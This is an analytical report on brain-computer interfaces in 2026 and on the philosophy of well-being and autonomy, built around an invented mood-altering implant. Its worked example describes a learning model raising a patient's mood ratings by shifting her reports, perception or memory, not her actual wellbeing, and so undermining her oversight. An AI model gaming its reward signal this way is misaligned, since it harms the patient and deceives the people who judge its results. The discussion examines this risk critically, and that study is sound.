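# AI systems with direct neural access: risks to human autonomy and perception

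## What neural access is and where the devices stand

Neural access is the ability of a system to record from a person's nervous system (read access), act on it (write access), or both. It usually relies on a brain-computer interface, a device that links neural activity to a computer, either through an implant or from outside the skull. Most trials of implanted interfaces enrol people with paralysis, who use them to move a cursor, type or speak through a machine. A trained AI model turns neural signals into commands, because the signals are too numerous and noisy for hand-written rules. If a device can stimulate the brain, a model can also choose what stimulation to deliver.

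### Recording neural activity

Neurons signal to one another with brief electrical pulses, and every recording method picks up either the pulses or something that follows from them.

Electroencephalography (EEG) reads voltages through electrodes on the scalp. It requires no surgery, but the skull blurs the signal, and each electrode registers the summed activity of a very large number of neurons. The AI company Zyphra (2026) released ZUNA, a model that cleans EEG recordings and predicts channels that the headset never measured. This helps a researcher with a faulty electrode, but part of the "brain signal" that reaches the next program may be the model's prediction.

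Implants record from closer to the neurons. The Utah array is a silicon chip, smaller than a contact lens, whose 96 electrodes sit in the motor cortex, the region that controls movement. The best evidence on how long the arrays last comes from BrainGate, a network of clinical trials that began implanting them in 2004. According to Infobae's *Implantes cerebrales en personas con parálisis siguieron captando señales* (2026), the BrainGate team reviewed 2,289 recording sessions from 14 people with 20 arrays and found signals for up to 7.3 years. On average, 35.6% of an array's electrodes picked up individual neurons, and that share fell by only 7 percentage points over the recording period. However, three of the 20 arrays lost much of their signal within the first year. The team was also reviewing its own early trials, which had no comparison group.

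Other implants sit farther from the neurons but require less invasive surgery. Precision Neuroscience (2026) places a thin film with up to 1,024 recording channels on the surface of the brain. It reports more than 100 patients so far, many of whom wore the film only during an operation or a hospital stay. Synchron, a New York company, avoids opening the skull. Surgeons thread its Stentrode, a mesh tube carrying electrodes, through the jugular vein into a blood vessel over the motor cortex.

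Ultrasound measures brain activity indirectly, through blood flow. When neurons fire, the body sends them more blood. Sound waves that pass through the skull scatter off the red blood cells, so a computer can map where the flow has changed. Aleph's *Ultrasound imaging of the brain* (2026) argues that 1,000 electrodes capture at most 0.001% of the brain, whereas ultrasound could cover most of it in fine detail. The image Aleph has published shows the blood vessels in a living person's brain, taken through the intact skull. It shows anatomy and contains no decoded thought. The good recordings of brain activity by this method came from people and animals with part of the skull removed.

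### Altering neural activity

Electrical stimulation is the oldest and best established method. Current from an electrode changes the voltage across the membranes of nearby neurons, which makes them more or less likely to fire. Doctors have used deep brain stimulation for decades to treat the tremor and stiffness of Parkinson's disease. In this treatment, a battery-powered unit in the chest sends current to electrodes deep in the brain.

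Magnetic stimulation needs no implant. A coil held against the head produces a rapidly changing magnetic field, which induces a current in the cortex below. The field reaches shallow regions well but deep ones poorly, and focused ultrasound can reach deeper. At low intensity, ultrasound's pressure waves raise or lower neural activity, although researchers still disagree about the mechanism.

Light offers the finest control because it can activate one type of neuron without affecting its neighbours. Researchers must first genetically modify the neurons to produce a light-sensitive protein. In the brain, this technique, called optogenetics, remains a tool for animal experiments. The eye is more accessible, and Neurotech Reports' *Vendors Report Progress with Cortical Visual Prosthetics* lists optogenetic retinal implants among the projects of Science Corp., a company that makes visual prostheses.

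### Decoders, encoders and closed loops

A decoder is a model that infers words, movements or states from neural signals. The simplest kind, for a cursor, fits in one line. Let x be the list of firing rates across the electrodes at some moment and v the velocity that the user intends. The decoder estimates

v ≈ W x

where W is a table of weights, one for each pairing of an electrode with a direction. To find W, researchers show the participant a target, ask them to imagine moving towards it, and let the computer pick the weights that make the squared error between W x and the requested movement as small as possible. Modern decoders replace W with a neural network, but the recipe is similar, and so is its assumption that during calibration the participant really did intend what the researchers asked for.

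The decoder's weights become outdated because electrodes shift and tissue changes, so the same intention produces a somewhat different signal the next week. Participants in the trials of Neuralink, Elon Musk's implant company, used to spend about 10 minutes on most days recalibrating. In October 2026 the company said that it had trained models on more than 50,000 hours of recordings, most of them unlabeled, and had cut recalibration to roughly 10 minutes a week for some participants. Chip.pl's *50 tysięcy godzin pracy ludzkiego mózgu nauczyło Neuralink nowej sztuczki* (2026) attributes the figures to Neuralink's own technical publication.

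Neuralink calls those models "neural encoders" because they compress raw signals into a steadier form before decoding. In neuroscience, an encoder more often works in the opposite direction, predicting the neural response to a stimulus or choosing stimulation to produce a wanted response. To choose stimulation, the program searches for the pulses whose predicted effect is closest to a target pattern of activity. This report uses "encoder" in the neuroscience sense from here on, because that sense matters more to concerns about write access.

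A closed-loop system measures neural activity, acts on it, measures the result and adjusts its next action. It needs neither a learning model nor an implant. Philips, for example, has sold a sleep headband that detects deep sleep from scalp signals and plays quiet tones timed to it. The tones reach the brain only through the ears, but they change its activity, and the headband measures the change.

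### Four levels of access

What a system can do to a person depends on which of these parts it has and who or what chooses its actions. Systems fall into four levels on this basis.

At level one, the system controls what reaches the eyes and ears but has no contact with the nervous system. A headset such as Apple's Vision Pro can replace most of what its wearer sees. Because the senses already carry a lot of information into the brain, a level-one system run by a capable model might influence its user more than a crude implant could.

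Level two devices only read from the brain. Neuralink's N1 implant records from the motor cortex and sends the signals to software that turns them into cursor movements. It can influence what the brain does next only through what the user sees on the screen. Levels one and two combine easily. Synchron (2025) demonstrated its Stentrode with a Vision Pro, and a man with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS, a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling movement) used them together to control the lights, music and heating in his home.

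At level three, a device writes to the brain by fixed rules. In conventional deep brain stimulation, a clinician sets the strength, width and frequency of the pulses, and the device repeats them until the next appointment. Some epilepsy stimulators also record brain activity and send pulses when they detect the start of a seizure. They run in a closed loop, but they belong at this level because a doctor has set both the trigger and the response. Cortical implants for blindness also write to the brain, but their level depends on whether a fixed rule or a learning model picks the pulses. Rush, a university medical centre in Chicago, lists a first-phase trial of such implants, which uses wireless electrode arrays in the brains of blind people who could see for at least their first ten years.

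At level four, the system both reads and writes, in a loop run by a learning model. The model learns which stimulation produces which result and may later act on a rule that no clinician wrote. No company has brought such a device to market. Epia Neuro, a San Francisco start-up, advertises a "read/write" implant with AI support for stroke survivors. But Fierce Biotech's *Epia Neuro launches with BCI device to help stroke patients* (2026) reports that the AI interprets intended movements and drives a motorised grip, which is level-two work, and that the first demonstrations in people had not yet taken place in April.

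### Where the devices stand in December 2026

The human evidence is at level two. Neuralink's N1 has 1,024 electrodes on 64 threads, each thinner than a hair, which a surgical robot inserts. The product built around it is called "Telepathy", according to Business Today's *Control computers with your thoughts*. The first participant, Noland Arbaugh, received his implant in January 2024. Some weeks later several threads slipped out of his brain and he lost control of the cursor, which engineers restored by changing the algorithm. The company had implanted 12 people by September 2025 and counted 21 participants at the end of January 2026, according to Clubic's *Elon Musk promet de rendre la vue aux aveugles*. By late November it claimed more than 30. Musk had predicted in July 2024 that a thousand people would have the implant by 2026.

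On 25 November 2026 Neuralink announced that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved a pivotal trial of its Telepathy implant in people with ALS. Early feasibility trials test whether a device works and whether patients tolerate it. A pivotal trial gathers the evidence a regulator needs before it can allow sales, as Expansión's *Neuralink obtiene el aval de la FDA* (2026) explains. Neuralink calls this the first pivotal trial of an implantable brain-computer interface in the United States. Engadget's *Neuralink receives FDA approval for 'pivotal' brain implant trial in ALS patients* (2026) notes that the company did not say how many people would take part. No implanted interface of this kind yet has FDA approval for general use. Early in 2026 China's regulator had already approved a system from Neuracle, a Shanghai company, that restores some hand movement after spinal cord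 injury. Fierce Biotech describes this as the first commercial approval anywhere.

Neuralink is also giving software a larger role after the signal leaves the brain. In one experimental cursor, the system infers which object the user wants and jumps straight to it, Chip.pl reports. The company is testing a version of Grok, the AI model from another Musk company, that a user summons by thinking "Hey Neuralink" and that then carries out tasks for them. The implant in these tests still only reads brain signals, but the user specifies less of each action as the software fills in more.

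Blindsight, Neuralink's planned implant for blind people, would write to the brain. A camera would capture the scene and electrodes would stimulate the visual cortex, giving coarse vision at first. In September 2024 the FDA named it a "Breakthrough Device", a status that speeds up regulatory review. IBTimes UK's *Superhuman Capabilities* stresses that this status is neither marketing approval nor evidence that the device is safe and effective. It does not authorise a trial in people either. Musk said in March 2025 that the first person would receive Blindsight before the end of that year. On 3 December 2026 he said that the first implant would come "soon". The Romanian news report *Elon Musk anunță că implantul cerebral Neuralink este aproape de lansare* (2026) states that nobody has yet tested it in humans, and the company's published results come from monkeys. Given that record, "soon"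 deserves little weight as a forecast. Other groups are ahead of Neuralink. IEEE Spectrum notes that Orion, an older cortical implant, has reached a clinical trial, though no company has commercialised a visual prosthesis that uses a brain implant.

Ten volunteers in the United States and Australia received Synchron's first Stentrode and used it to send messages, browse the internet and shop. In November 2026 the company confirmed it had paused trials of the second generation because of a fault in the cable between the implant and its electronics. It said it had found no safety problem and the FDA had not ordered the pause, according to Infobae's *Synchron, rival de Neuralink, frenó las pruebas de su implante cerebral* (2026), which relays reporting by *Wired*.

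In March 2025, Synchron presented Chiral as a "foundation model" of human cognition, meaning a large model trained on neural data the way language models are trained on text. The announcement was a plan for future work. Synchron said that it and the chip maker Nvidia "will train" the model, and it reported a total of 20 patient-years of implant use, a modest amount of data from one small region of the brain. Yet a company description on the site of NRFC, an Australian government investment fund, says that the implant is "now powered by Chiral AI". Both statements could be true if some early version now helps to decode movement. Neither comes with a published test, and a model of intended hand movements would be a long way from a model of cognition.

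Investors are also funding ultrasound. Merge Labs, which OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman co-founded, raised $252 million in January 2026, including an undisclosed amount from OpenAI. The company wants to reach more neurons than electrodes can, with less invasive hardware. The Decoder's *OpenAI invests in Merge Labs, a brain-computer interface startup* describes that aim but no working device. Constantin (2026), in *The pieces are finally in place*, reported in October that a smaller firm, Bridge Neurotech, had raised $13.5 million to read the brain by ultrasound without surgery. This funding is evidence of what investors expect, not of what ultrasound can yet do through an intact skull.

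### The example implant

No level-four product exists yet, so the worked examples use an invented one. This implant estimates its user's mood from neural signals and adjusts its stimulation to raise the mood that the user reports. In the examples, the user is a woman with long-standing depression. When she enters a mood rating, the implant compares it with the signals it recorded and the pulses it delivered, and a learning model makes later pulses more like those that preceded higher ratings. Each component has some counterpart in existing research, but nobody has built or sold this device, and the examples are not evidence about a real one.

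People oversee a machine by perceiving what it does, remembering how things were before, and judging whether they like the change. The central difficulty is that an implant like hers may affect all three. If she reports after six months that she feels much better and wants to keep it, the treatment may have worked. The stimulation may also have made her notice less of what used to trouble her, coloured her memory of the months before surgery, or lowered her standard for a good day. She could sincerely give the same report in each case, and the implant's model would count it as a success.

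## Deciding what would be lost: the experience machine

If the woman with the implant really does feel better, she may have lost nothing by noticing less of what used to trouble her. That follows from hedonism about well-being, the theory that a person's life goes well or badly for her only through the pleasure and pain she feels. On this theory, a mistaken picture of the world harms her only if it eventually makes her feel worse. The best-known argument against hedonism comes from the American philosopher Robert Nozick, who in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) imagined a machine with complete write access to the brain.

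### Nozick's argument

The user of Nozick's machine floats in a tank with electrodes attached to her brain. Neuropsychologists stimulate her brain so that she thinks and feels that she is writing a great novel or making a friend. She chooses two years of experiences from a large library, and while they last she believes they are really happening. Then she spends a few minutes or hours out of the tank and chooses the next two years. Others can plug in too, so nobody needs her to stay outside. Nozick asked his readers whether they would plug in and expected most of them to refuse.

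It takes several steps to get from that refusal to a conclusion about hedonism. The philosophers Weijers and Nicholls (2018), in *Freebie Problem*, set the argument out as an inference to the best explanation. In outline it runs:

1. Judged only by how it feels from the inside, life in the machine would be much better than life outside it.
2. Most reasonable people, even when they set aside their duties to others, would choose life outside.
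3. The best explanation of that choice is that contact with reality matters to them for its own sake.
4. The best explanation of its mattering to so many people is that contact with reality is good for people in itself.
5. So something besides pleasure makes a life go better, and hedonism is false.

Premise 1 is a stipulation of the story. Premise 2 is a factual claim that Nozick never tested. Most of the later experiments test premise 3 by looking for another explanation of the refusal. Premise 4 is also open to doubt, but it is weaker than the claim in an older version of the argument, that the value of reality follows directly from the fact that most people value it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* calls that deduction invalid, since most people value wealth and it does not follow that everyone should.

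Nozick gave three reasons for staying out of the machine. People want to do certain things, not just have the experience of doing them. They also want to be a certain sort of person, and Nozick called someone who has spent decades in a tank an "indeterminate blob", neither brave nor cowardly. Finally, the machine confines its user to a world that other people have made and prevents contact with anything deeper.

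Nozick then imagined further machines to meet the first two reasons. *An Intentionalist Refutation of the “Experience Machine” Debate* (Agheli, 2020) describes a transformation machine, which makes its user into whatever she wishes to be, and a result machine, which produces whatever her actions would have produced. With these machines, she could be brave and the novel would exist. Nozick thought that people would still refuse, because they want to live their lives themselves rather than have machines do it for them. A mood implant resembles the transformation machine more than the tank, since it changes the person and leaves the world alone. Nozick's case is weaker here, because many people take antidepressants without feeling that the drug lives their life for them.

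In *The Examined Life* (1989), Nozick revised the thought experiment so that the user enters for the rest of her life and forgets having done so, and "friendly and trustworthy beings from another galaxy" supply the machines. Staying for life makes the case a better test of hedonism, because some people had refused the original machine for the hedonistic reason that getting out every two years would be depressing. But it also removes the user's only chance to reconsider while knowing that she has been in the machine.

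### Testing the intuition

Felipe De Brigard's *If You Like It, Does It Matter If It's Real?* (2010) reverses the choice. A stranger comes to the door and explains that the reader has spent her whole life so far in an experience machine. Someone made a mistake, and she may now stay or go back to her real life. If she stays, they will "remove the memories of this conversation taking place", in the wording quoted in McConnell Center's *A Response to Experience Machine* (2022).

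De Brigard gave the story to 72 undergraduates, 24 for each of three versions, and The Chronicle of Higher Education reported the results. Of those told nothing about their real life, 54% wanted to go back to it, compared with 13% of those told they were really in a maximum-security prison and 50% of those told they were really a multimillionaire artist in Monaco. The 13% applies only to the prison version, though it is sometimes cited as the result of the whole study. The groups were so small that the difference between 54% and 50% is one student, and each of those two figures has a margin of error of about 20 points either way.

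De Brigard's explanation was status quo bias, an irrational preference for things to stay as they are. The bias is well known outside philosophy. Weijers (2013), in *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments*, describes experiments in which students randomly received a mug or a chocolate bar and could swap it for the other at no cost, but only about 10% did. People tend to weigh a loss about twice as heavily as an equal gain, and both plugging into Nozick's machine and leaving De Brigard's mean losing the only life one knows. De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn’t Matter*, adds risk aversion as another explanation.

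Status quo bias cannot fully explain even De Brigard's own results. The machine was the status quo in all three versions, yet 87% of students chose to stay when the alternative was prison and only 50% when it was Monaco, so they were also weighing how pleasant each life would be. In the version without details, about half chose to give up a familiar life for one they knew only to be real. A preference for the familiar cannot explain that choice, though curiosity may explain it for some of them.

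After six months, a clinic would ask the woman with the implant whether she wants to keep it, which is close to De Brigard's question. By then the implant is her status quo, so her "yes" is weaker evidence than it would have been before surgery, even if the stimulation has not affected her judgement.

Dan Weijers objected that De Brigard had only reversed the bias. In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (2014), he tried to remove it with a story about a stranger called Boris. Boris has spent half his life in a machine and half in reality without noticing the switches, and nearly all his best experiences came from the machine. He must now settle in one or the other, and he will not remember choosing. Of 82 first-year students, about 55% said the machine would be best for him. Of 79 who read Nozick's original story, 16% said they would plug in.

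Three changes separate those two stories, and Weijers (2018) estimated the effect of each in a later talk, *Experience Machine Experiments*. Removing distractions, such as doubts about whether the machine works, raised the share of people choosing the machine by 16 percentage points. Asking about a stranger instead of oneself and splitting Boris's past evenly between machine and reality each added 12. On these figures, status quo bias in the strict sense explains under a third of the gap, though choosing for a stranger may also weaken that bias. About 45% still chose reality for Boris even though it clearly meant less pleasure for him, and Weijers concluded that the scenario gave no strong evidence for or against theories, such as hedonism, that measure well-being by experience alone.

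Much of what people value about reality may be other people. Basil Smith, another critic of De Brigard, pointed out that leaving the machine also meant leaving everyone one knew. Weijers tested this idea in two online surveys. In the first, 42% of 140 American adults thought it best for themselves to accept a permanent place in a machine. In the second, 101 others read that their friends and family had all gone into machines of their own, and 68% thought it best for themselves to accept. In the first survey, people who had felt depressed for more of the past week were more willing to enter, and each step up the depression scale cut the odds of refusal by about 42%. Weijers labelled this part of his analysis "fishing" because he had looked at many variables without correcting for their number. The second survey showed no clear link. If the link is real, the people most likely to receive a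 mood implant are also the most willing to give up contact with reality for relief. That may be reasonable, but their willingness makes it more important to tell them if the device provides relief by reducing their contact with reality.

Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven (2018) replaced the tank with a pill. In their study, 29% of participants would enter a machine that made nearly all their experiences pleasurable, while 53% would take a pill with a similar effect. A second pill, which improved a person's abilities and did not act directly on her experiences, attracted 89%. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats the experience pill as a different thought experiment, because someone who swallows it still perceives the real world and loses only the fit between her feelings and her situation. That is a fair objection to using the pill against Nozick, but the same difference makes the pill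 a better model of a mood implant than the tank is. It also matters which pill the implant resembles, though a patient's mood rating could be the same with either. A device that lets a depressed woman get up and see her friends helps her function, while one that makes her content to stay in bed changes only how she feels.

In all these stories the machine offers more pleasure than reality does. Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, argues that the stories therefore can't be used to show that people care only about pleasure, since someone may value both pleasure and reality and think that enough pleasure outweighs reality. Rowland rewrote the Boris story so that both lives would be equally happy and gave it to 81 people online, of whom 73 chose reality. Participants had no "makes no difference" option, but they were also asked for their reasons, and only one of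 the 73 wrote that the choice did not matter.

Weijers and Nicholls call the difficulty with such designs the freebie problem. When pleasure is equal, choosing reality sacrifices none of it, so even someone who is 99% sure of hedonism should choose reality in case hedonism is wrong. Rowland's result therefore gives little reason to reject hedonism, but it is more useful to someone choosing between devices. If two implants would relieve a patient's depression equally well and at the same risk, but only one would distort what she perceives or remembers, she should have the other, and deciding this doesn't require settling the theory of well-being.

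### Replies from hedonists, and from Chalmers

Hedonists have also answered Nozick without surveys. Matthew Silverstein (2000) argued that pleasure shapes all our desires, including the desire for contact with reality. Facing facts has usually brought people pleasure, so they have come to want it, and their refusal to plug in reflects a desire that pleasure produced. This argument requires a strong psychological theory, that people ultimately pursue only pleasure, and the refusal looks like a counterexample. Silverstein has to posit a hidden desire for pleasure behind a choice that gives pleasure up. It is easier to believe the more modest claim that some people refuse because the thought of plugging in upsets them now, much as people avoid the dentist.

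Roger Crisp (2006) compares two lives that feel identical. In one, a woman writes a great novel, and in the other, a machine makes her think she has. Crisp concedes that the first life seems better but doubts that we should trust this impression. He argues that groups that prized real accomplishment would have done well in our evolutionary past, whether or not accomplishment is good for the person who achieves it, and that people often get more pleasure by aiming at something other than pleasure. But evolution also shaped our attitude to pleasure, so a hedonist who uses evolution to discredit our attitude to accomplishment needs to explain why it doesn't discredit both. The usual explanation is that anyone in pain can tell directly that pain is bad, but philosophers disagree about how much this shows.

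Fred Feldman (2004) changes the theory instead. He treats pleasure as the attitude of being pleased about something, and in one version of his view, a pleasure is worth more when that thing is true. A woman who is pleased that her marriage has recovered gains less if it has not. This version gives the answer most people want about the machine, but only by conceding Nozick's main point, since two lives that feel the same can now differ in value. Someone who accepts it has to check both whether a patient is content and whether what the patient is content about is true.

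David Chalmers questions the assumption, usually shared by both sides, that life in a machine is unreal. In *Reality+* (2022) he argues that virtual objects are real objects made of data, which exist in a computer and have effects there and on people. He traces much of the unease about Nozick's tank to features that virtual worlds need not have. The tank's experiences are scripted, so its user never really decides anything. People in an ordinary virtual world make their own choices, and they usually know where they are and deal with other real people. Chalmers thinks they can live meaningful lives there. He is not much troubled that such a world is man-made, since cities are too.

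This argument works well for a headset or a virtual world that someone enters knowingly, but it is much weaker for a device that alters how a person perceives the ordinary world. Suppose stimulation makes a worried husband's face look calm to his wife. She now has a false belief about her real husband, not an encounter with a virtual one who is calm.

### From the tank to an implant

The example implant differs from Nozick's machine on four points that affect which of these arguments apply to it.

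| | Nozick's machine | The example implant |
|---|---|---|
| Does the user choose to enter? | Yes, knowing exactly what it does. | She chooses surgery for depression. A learning model later chooses the pulses, and neither she nor her doctor may foresee their side effects. |
| Is the replacement total? | Yes. Every experience comes from the machine. | No. Her body, home and friends stay real, while her mood changes and perhaps also what she notices and recalls. |
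| Does she remember choosing? | Not while she is inside. In the 1974 version she comes out every two years and chooses again. | She remembers the surgery. She cannot remember agreeing to changes that she never noticed. |
| Whose interests does the operator serve? | Hers, in the 1989 version. | Possibly hers, but a company also has revenue to earn, and the model raises whatever score it receives. |

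Two of Nozick's reasons lose force when the influence is partial. The woman still goes to work and treats people well or badly, so she still does things and is a certain kind of person. A narrower complaint remains wherever the device has come between her and a particular fact. The philosopher Shelly Kagan (1994) described a case closer to hers than the tank is. A businessman is happy because he believes that his family loves him and his colleagues respect him, but all of them are deceiving him for their own gain. His office and his house are real, he never agreed to the deception, and he never notices it. Most people judge his life worse than that of a man who feels the same and whose beliefs are true. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer (2014) suspect that moral judgement distorts comparisons of such lives. That is plausible for Kagan's case, since readers may blame the deceivers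 and then rate the businessman's life lower. When a device deceives by accident, there is nobody to blame in that way, so the intuition may well be weaker.

If the woman never notices the influence, the argument from status quo bias also applies less well. It explains away a refusal to enter the machine, but she never faces that choice, since the change can arrive in steps too small to prompt a decision. The device's modest effects also help to hide it. Christopher Belshaw (2014) observed that the tank would have to tamper heavily with its users' memories, because an ordinary person who suddenly rivalled Proust would find it odd. A device that only makes someone's week slightly better would have little to erase, because nobody would find that odd.

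A periodic check helps only if the user keeps the result. Joshua Greene, a psychologist and philosopher, imagined a company that wakes its clients every ten years to ask whether they are satisfied. An employee tells the client that he has already said yes three times and will forget this conversation too if he says yes again, so the client has to trust the company's account of his earlier answers.

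One objection is that nobody asked the woman about these particular changes. It hardly appears in Nozick because he rules it out. Whether this wrongs her even if she benefits depends on what claim a person has over her own mind, and hedonism has no direct answer to that question.

The last row of the table also affects how to interpret the surveys. Weijers found that about a third of those who refused Nozick's machine gave reasons that contradicted the thought experiment's assumptions, for instance that the machine might malfunction or fail to provide the promised experiences. Philosophers call this imaginative resistance and rightly discount it, because the scenario stipulates that the machine works perfectly. No one can guarantee that an implant will work perfectly, so the same doubts are sensible questions to ask its manufacturer.

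### What deception costs a hedonist

Bramble, in *A New Defense of Hedonism about Well-Being*, bases hedonism on what he calls the experience requirement: something can benefit or harm a being only if it affects how that being's life feels. If hedonism is true after all, deception does not harm the user in Nozick's tank, because the thought experiment stipulates that her experiences are wonderful. The woman with the implant has no such guarantee. She and her doctors have to find out whether she feels good, largely from her own reports.

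Let *h* be how she actually feels on a scale from 0 to 10, *r* the rating she enters, and *b* any shift in her ratings that the device causes without changing how she feels. Then

r = h + b

Before surgery she feels 4 and enters 4. Six months later she enters 7. If *h* has risen to 7 and *b* is zero, the treatment has worked. If *h* is still 4 and *b* is 3, the device has lowered her standard for a good day, and a hedonist would see no improvement. The model receives only the rating *r*, which is 7 in both cases.

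She might normally notice the error by remembering earlier months, but the device may have altered those memories too. She could then be unhappy for years and keep recommending the implant.

Deception can also do harm when the good feeling it produces is genuine. If she truly feels 7 because she no longer notices that her husband is unhappy, a hedonist must weigh those pleasant months against the years after he leaves. Worry is unpleasant, but it often prevents something worse. A hedonist counts happiness over her whole life, and her future happiness depends on noticing problems in time to act on them.

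Someone assessing the implant therefore does not need to settle the dispute about hedonism. If Nozick is right, a patient who loses contact with reality has lost something good in itself. Even if he is wrong, she has lost her means of finding out that her experience is going badly, and no one can rely on her contentment as a sign that it is going well.

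## Deciding what should be protected: cognitive liberty and autonomy

Cognitive liberty is a person's claim to control their own mind, both to use mind-altering technology and to refuse it. Whether the woman with the implant is wronged by changes she never agreed to depends partly on claims like this and partly on what makes a desire someone's own. Lawyers have mostly worked on the claims, while philosophers have mostly worked on what makes a desire someone's own.

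### From drug law to neurorights

The lawyer Richard Glen Boire and the neuroethicist Wrye Sententia coined the term "cognitive liberty" around 2000 and founded a small American non-profit to promote it. Sententia summarized their position in two rules. Nobody should be forced to use a drug or device that acts on the brain unless they endanger others, and nobody should be banned from using one if doing so harms no one else. The first rule led Boire to file a US Supreme Court brief against forcibly medicating a defendant so that he could stand trial. The second made the pair allies of drug-law reformers.

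Jan Christoph Bublitz and Reinhard Merkel, legal scholars in Hamburg, made a legal case for the idea in *Crimes Against Minds* (2014). They observed that the law protects bodies systematically but minds only in some cases. Cutting off someone's hair may be a crime, for example, while deliberately causing mental suffering often is not. They proposed a human right to mental self-determination and a new criminal offence of severe interference with another person's mind.

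Douglas and Forsberg (2021), in *Three Rationales for a Legal Right to Mental Integrity*, think that part of this argument needs more support. Bublitz and Merkel take it as obvious that governments must not use neurotechnology to rewrite citizens' desires, and infer that citizens have a right against it, but the harm such programmes would do could be enough to justify a ban. Douglas and Forsberg instead compare two cases. In one, a barista thinks a customer looks sad and secretly puts a mild, short-acting antidepressant in his coffee. In the other, he looks wheezy and she secretly puts in an asthma drug. Both drugs enter his body in the same way and both help him, yet changing his mood seems to Douglas and Forsberg worse, or wrong in a different way. This suggests a duty not to interfere with people's minds, in addition to the duty not to interfere with their bodies. The evidence is fairly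 weak, since a reader may just assume that mood drugs are riskier, and Douglas and Forsberg take no stand on whether the case for a legal right succeeds.

In 2017 Marcello Ienca and Roberto Andorno proposed four rights: cognitive liberty, mental privacy, mental integrity and psychological continuity. The same year, the neuroscientist Rafael Yuste and colleagues named four areas of concern: privacy and consent, agency and identity, augmentation, and bias. They wanted treaties to protect identity and agency, and called such protections "neurorights". The Neurorights Foundation, which Yuste co-founded, later campaigned for five neurorights. The legal scholar Nita Farahany, in *The Battle for Your Brain* (2023), prefers a single right to cognitive liberty, which would guide how courts interpret the existing rights to privacy, freedom of thought and self-determination.

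| Proposed right | What it protects | A violation that falls under it alone |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive liberty | The choice to use or refuse technology that acts on the mind | A government forbids the woman a safe implant that she wants. |
| Mental self-determination | Control over one's mind, against both interference and legal duties about what it contains | A law makes it an offence to hold a certain belief. Nobody uses any device to enforce it. |
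| Mental privacy | Neural signals and what others infer from them | The manufacturer sells her mood record to an insurer. Nothing in her changes. |
| Mental integrity, in Ienca and Andorno's sense | Mental health | She accepts an update, and a careless error in it leaves her anxious for a month. |
| Psychological continuity, or personal identity | The habits, preferences and character that make her the same person over time | A treatment she agreed to slowly and painlessly turns her from a reserved woman into an outgoing one. |
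| Agency, or free will | Making one's own decisions | A speech interface finishes a paralysed man's sentences before he has decided what to say. |
| Fair access to augmentation | An equal chance to benefit | Only the rich can buy an implant that improves memory. |
| Protection from bias | Equal treatment by the algorithms | A decoder trained mostly on men misreads women's moods. |

The cases involve different rights only if each right is defined narrowly. Someone who hacks the implant and makes her panic infringes several of these rights at once. Some authors also use "cognitive liberty" for what Bublitz and Merkel call mental self-determination. Bublitz later spelled out its wider definition, which *Critical Reflections on the Need for a Right to Mental Self-Determination* quotes.

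"Mental integrity" also has two meanings. Ienca and Andorno use it to mean a right against mental harm, while Douglas and Forsberg use it to mean a right against significant interference without consent, whether or not it causes harm. The barista who secretly cheers up her customer violates it only in Douglas and Forsberg's sense. The same is true of the device if it has made the woman happier in a way she never agreed to.

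Psychological continuity comes from a philosophical theory of what makes someone the same person over time. Ligthart, Dore-Horgan and Meynen (2025) explain in *The Negative Dimension* that continuity is hard to lose in Derek Parfit's version of the theory. A person's identity survives each day on which she keeps at least half of the psychological connections, such as memories, beliefs and intentions, that people normally keep over a day. They doubt that targeted stimulation, such as a weak current meant to reduce an offender's aggression, would break more than half. Gradual change might never fail Parfit's test. If a device removed 1% of the woman's remaining connections to her old self every day, she would pass the test each day, yet fewer than 3% would be left after a year. Marya Schechtman's theory of narrative identity is instead about which traits belong to someone, and it bases the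 answer on the life story she tells about herself. That fits the worry better, but the device may influence how the woman tells her story.

### Whose desire is it?

Suppose the woman had planned to return to teaching once she was well. Six months after surgery, she no longer wants to. She enjoys quiet days at home and is glad to feel less ambitious. Nobody intended this change. The model delivered more of the pulses that preceded her best ratings, and those pulses also happened to dull her ambition. Her clinic has to decide whether her new desire to stay home is her own.

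Harry Frankfurt argued in 1971 that whether a desire is a person's own depends on how it fits with their other desires. A first-order desire is for something like staying at home. A higher-order desire is about another desire, such as wanting to be moved by it or wishing it would go away. On this view, an addict who hates his craving acts on a desire he doesn't want to act on, so it remains foreign to him, while an addict who is glad of his craving has made it his own.

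This test does catch some problems. *The foundational role of autonomy for brain-computer interfaces* (Richter, 2026) cites people with Parkinson's disease who, after deep brain stimulation, did not recognise what moved them as their own and said they felt like "a robot" or "an electric doll".

The woman passes the test because she wants to stay at home and is glad that she wants to. But the implant may have produced her approval along with the desire. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 90% of patients whose plans change through genuine recovery approve of the change. If an implant altered only what patients wanted, perhaps 30% would approve, so approval would be three times as likely after recovery as after such an alteration. If the implant also altered their approval, 90% would approve in either case, and the clinic couldn't use her approval to tell the two apart. Asking whether she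 approves of her approval doesn't help, since the implant could have changed that too.

Frankfurt was willing to accept this. He held that once a person identifies with a desire, it doesn't matter what caused her to do so. He has a point, because nobody chooses the upbringing that forms their values, and a clinic that dismissed every desire with an outside cause would also have to dismiss her wish to teach.

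John Christman adds a condition about how a desire developed. On his 1991 account, a desire is a person's own if she did not resist its development, or would not have resisted had she paid attention to it, provided that nothing was impairing her ability to reflect. The woman never noticed her ambition fading, so the clinic has to ask what she would have said if someone had shown her what the pulses were doing. Asking her now is not enough, because the pulses have changed her. What she said before surgery is better evidence, for example a written statement that she would give up some drive for relief.

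Alfred Mele, in *Autonomous Agents* (1995), describes two people who differ only in their history. Ann is a philosopher who works tirelessly because, over the years, she has come to value philosophy above all else. Beth has other interests until her dean hires brainwashers, who give her Ann's values overnight. Beth now wants what Ann wants and approves of it just as fully, so Frankfurt's test cannot tell them apart. Mele thinks that only Ann's values are her own, because Beth acquired hers in a way that bypassed her capacity to control her mental life. He makes an exception for changes that people arrange for themselves, which matters for medicine. The woman arranged to have her mood lifted, so her better mood can be her own even though the current bypassed her judgement. The exception does not cover her loss of interest in teaching, because she never arranged that.

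A clinic can apply a historical test only if it has records of what a patient wanted before treatment and what the device has done since. The test also doesn't settle whether the patient's consent to relief from depression would cover some loss of ambition if relief were impossible without it.

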